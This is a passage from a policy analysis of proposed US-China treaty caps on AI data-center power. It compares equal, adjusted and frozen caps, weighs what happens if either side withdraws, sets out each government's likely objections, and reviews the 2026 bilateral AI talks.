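| Version of the cap | IT load allowed, U.S. / China | Compute at the start, U.S. / China | Chinese compute with the cap full of CloudMatrix | Compute if Chinese systems match the GB200 and fill the cap, U.S. / China |
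|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 10 GW / 10 GW | 12,400 / 2,100 | 5,400 | 12,400 / 12,400 |
| Adjusted to equal compute | 10 GW / 23 GW | 12,400 / 2,100 | 12,400 | 12,400 / 28,500 |
| Frozen at present levels | 20 GW / 4 GW | 24,800 / 2,100 | 2,100 | 24,800 / 5,000 |

Equal and adjusted power caps would have the same effect at first. Under either, the United States would have to switch off half of its AI hardware, and China could keep running all of its own. The adjustment would not benefit China until it had filled the first 10 GW, which would take about two and a half years at Huawei's 2026 output. If China already had 8 GW instead of 4, it would reach that point in under a year. Both sides would therefore benefit greatly from a reliable count of China's AI hardware before they set the caps.

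A freeze instead favors the United States, which keeps all its hardware and a lead of nearly 12 to 1, while China has to stop expanding just as its factories are increasing output. Better Chinese chips would narrow the lead to 5 to 1, where it would stay for as long as the treaty lasted.

The last column assumes that American hardware does not improve, but it will. If American operators replaced their GB200 racks with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and peak compute per watt rose by 83 percent, their 10 GW would provide about 22,700 exaFLOP/s. China would then be well behind under equal power caps, but it would still be ahead under the adjusted caps if nobody had revised the ratio. The next table assumes that Chinese efficiency improves faster than American.

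| Version of the cap | Who gains now | Who gains if Chinese chips improve | Who expands fastest after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | China, because only the U.S. has to cut back | China, up to parity | U.S., if its idle chips stay in place |
| Adjusted to equal compute | China, by the same amount | China, which could overtake the U.S. | U.S. at first, possibly China once it has filled its sites |
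| Frozen at present levels | U.S. | China, but it stays far behind | China in percentage terms, if it stockpiles chips |

### What happens if one side leaves

A country that leaves the treaty needs chips, buildings and power before it can expand. Under the equal and adjusted caps, the United States would already have all three, because its 10 GW of switched-off GB200 systems would remain in finished data centers with working grid connections. Operators could restart them much faster than anyone could build new sites. That hardware would add 12,400 exaFLOP/s, as much compute as Huawei would produce in about 14 years at its 2026 rate.

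To close this loophole, the treaty could require the United States to remove or destroy the idle chips. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt and $40,000 each, 10 GW of chips cost about $200 billion. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion this year on compute clusters, so the owners would resist. A long notice period for withdrawal would be easier to agree on. A short one would help the side with idle hardware. For example, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, which would be long enough to restart a data center but not to build and connect a new one.

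China's spare electricity would matter more after a freeze. Suppose the freeze lasted three years and Huawei kept making chips at the 2026 rate without installing them. China would accumulate about 7 GW of unused Ascends with a peak of about 2,600 exaFLOP/s, more than the 2,100 it had when the freeze began. If China had also prepared buildings, it could more than double its compute soon after leaving the freeze, because its grid could probably supply the power.

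The United States would not need much electricity to keep up. It could match China's whole stockpile with GB200 systems drawing about 2.1 GW, two and a half times what Abilene draws today. The gas plants that Epoch AI listed in the eastern United States together have about 10 GW of spare capacity, although a developer would still have to build data centers nearby and find transformers. China's advantage in electricity would become decisive only if its chips improved or its stockpile grew several times larger.

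Adjusted caps carry a different long-term risk for the United States. If China eventually filled its 23 GW cap with CloudMatrix systems, it would have 23 GW of connected data centers. Operators can replace chips faster than utilities can build substations, so China could quickly install better chips, domestic or smuggled, in those buildings. The United States would have more than 10 GW of connected data centers only if it had kept its old sites in working order.

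### What each government would argue

Chinese officials would almost certainly reject a freeze. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept any agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi in September, Xi Jinping also proposed a Chinese-led open-source AI network for developing economies, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Computing services for other countries would use part of China's allowance.

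Equal power caps would be easier for Beijing to accept, but Chinese officials would have a good objection to the unit. China has abundant electricity and the United States has efficient chips, so a cap in watts would limit China's advantage but not the American one. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for a higher cap, looser export controls or a treaty that caps compute instead.

American officials could reply that the cap would restrict only the United States at first. American companies would switch off half their hardware, while Chinese companies could legally keep installing every chip they could make for years. In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, Hsiao reported. Bessent has argued that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so in his view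 a treaty that reduced the lead would also reduce security.

Some Americans could still favor a cap in watts. Anyone who accepts Cope's argument should worry about China having enough domestic chips, even inefficient ones. She writes that developers could then train on larger clusters of weaker hardware, so export controls would raise developers' costs more than block them. A power cap would limit those clusters, because weaker hardware needs more electricity for the same computation. It might also appeal to voters worried about their electricity bills. On this view, the best time to sign would be soon, while Chinese chips are scarce and the American side has more to offer.

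Equal caps at the present American level, 20 GW each in the illustration, would avoid the worst objection on each side, because American companies would keep everything they have and China could increase its power use fivefold. That growth would take about seven years at Huawei's 2026 output. With CloudMatrix systems, China would then have 10,700 exaFLOP/s to the American 24,800, and better chips could bring it to parity. American officials would still object that they had stopped adding power while China caught up, and Chinese officials would object that Nvidia's next systems would keep raising American compute under the same cap.

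The United States could offer chips in exchange for a lower Chinese cap. With 10 GW of power, China would have about 10,000 exaFLOP/s if it used H200s, compared with 5,400 if it used CloudMatrix. The H200 figure is four fifths of what the United States would have under an equal cap. But in November the Commerce Department took steps to tighten its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Salib and Goldstein would have the United States threaten to throttle trade with China to get a deal, rather than offer concessions. That might persuade China to negotiate, but if it signed under threat, it would have more reason to leave once its own chips were good enough.

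### Official talks in 2026

The two governments talked about AI several times in 2026, but no published outcome limits compute. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails at their Beijing summit in May and signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls. That kept the discussion manageable but removed the most obvious thing the United States could trade for a cap.

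The September summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A treaty with inspectors and megawatt limits is close to what he ruled out.

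Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Verifying that promise would be harder than reading a power meter, but keeping it does not require either country to give up computing power.

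Pressure for limits comes mostly from outside government. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September for slower development of the most advanced AI, and in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss it. Hsiao reported that even the executive who proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle import duty cuts and the future of a tariff truce.
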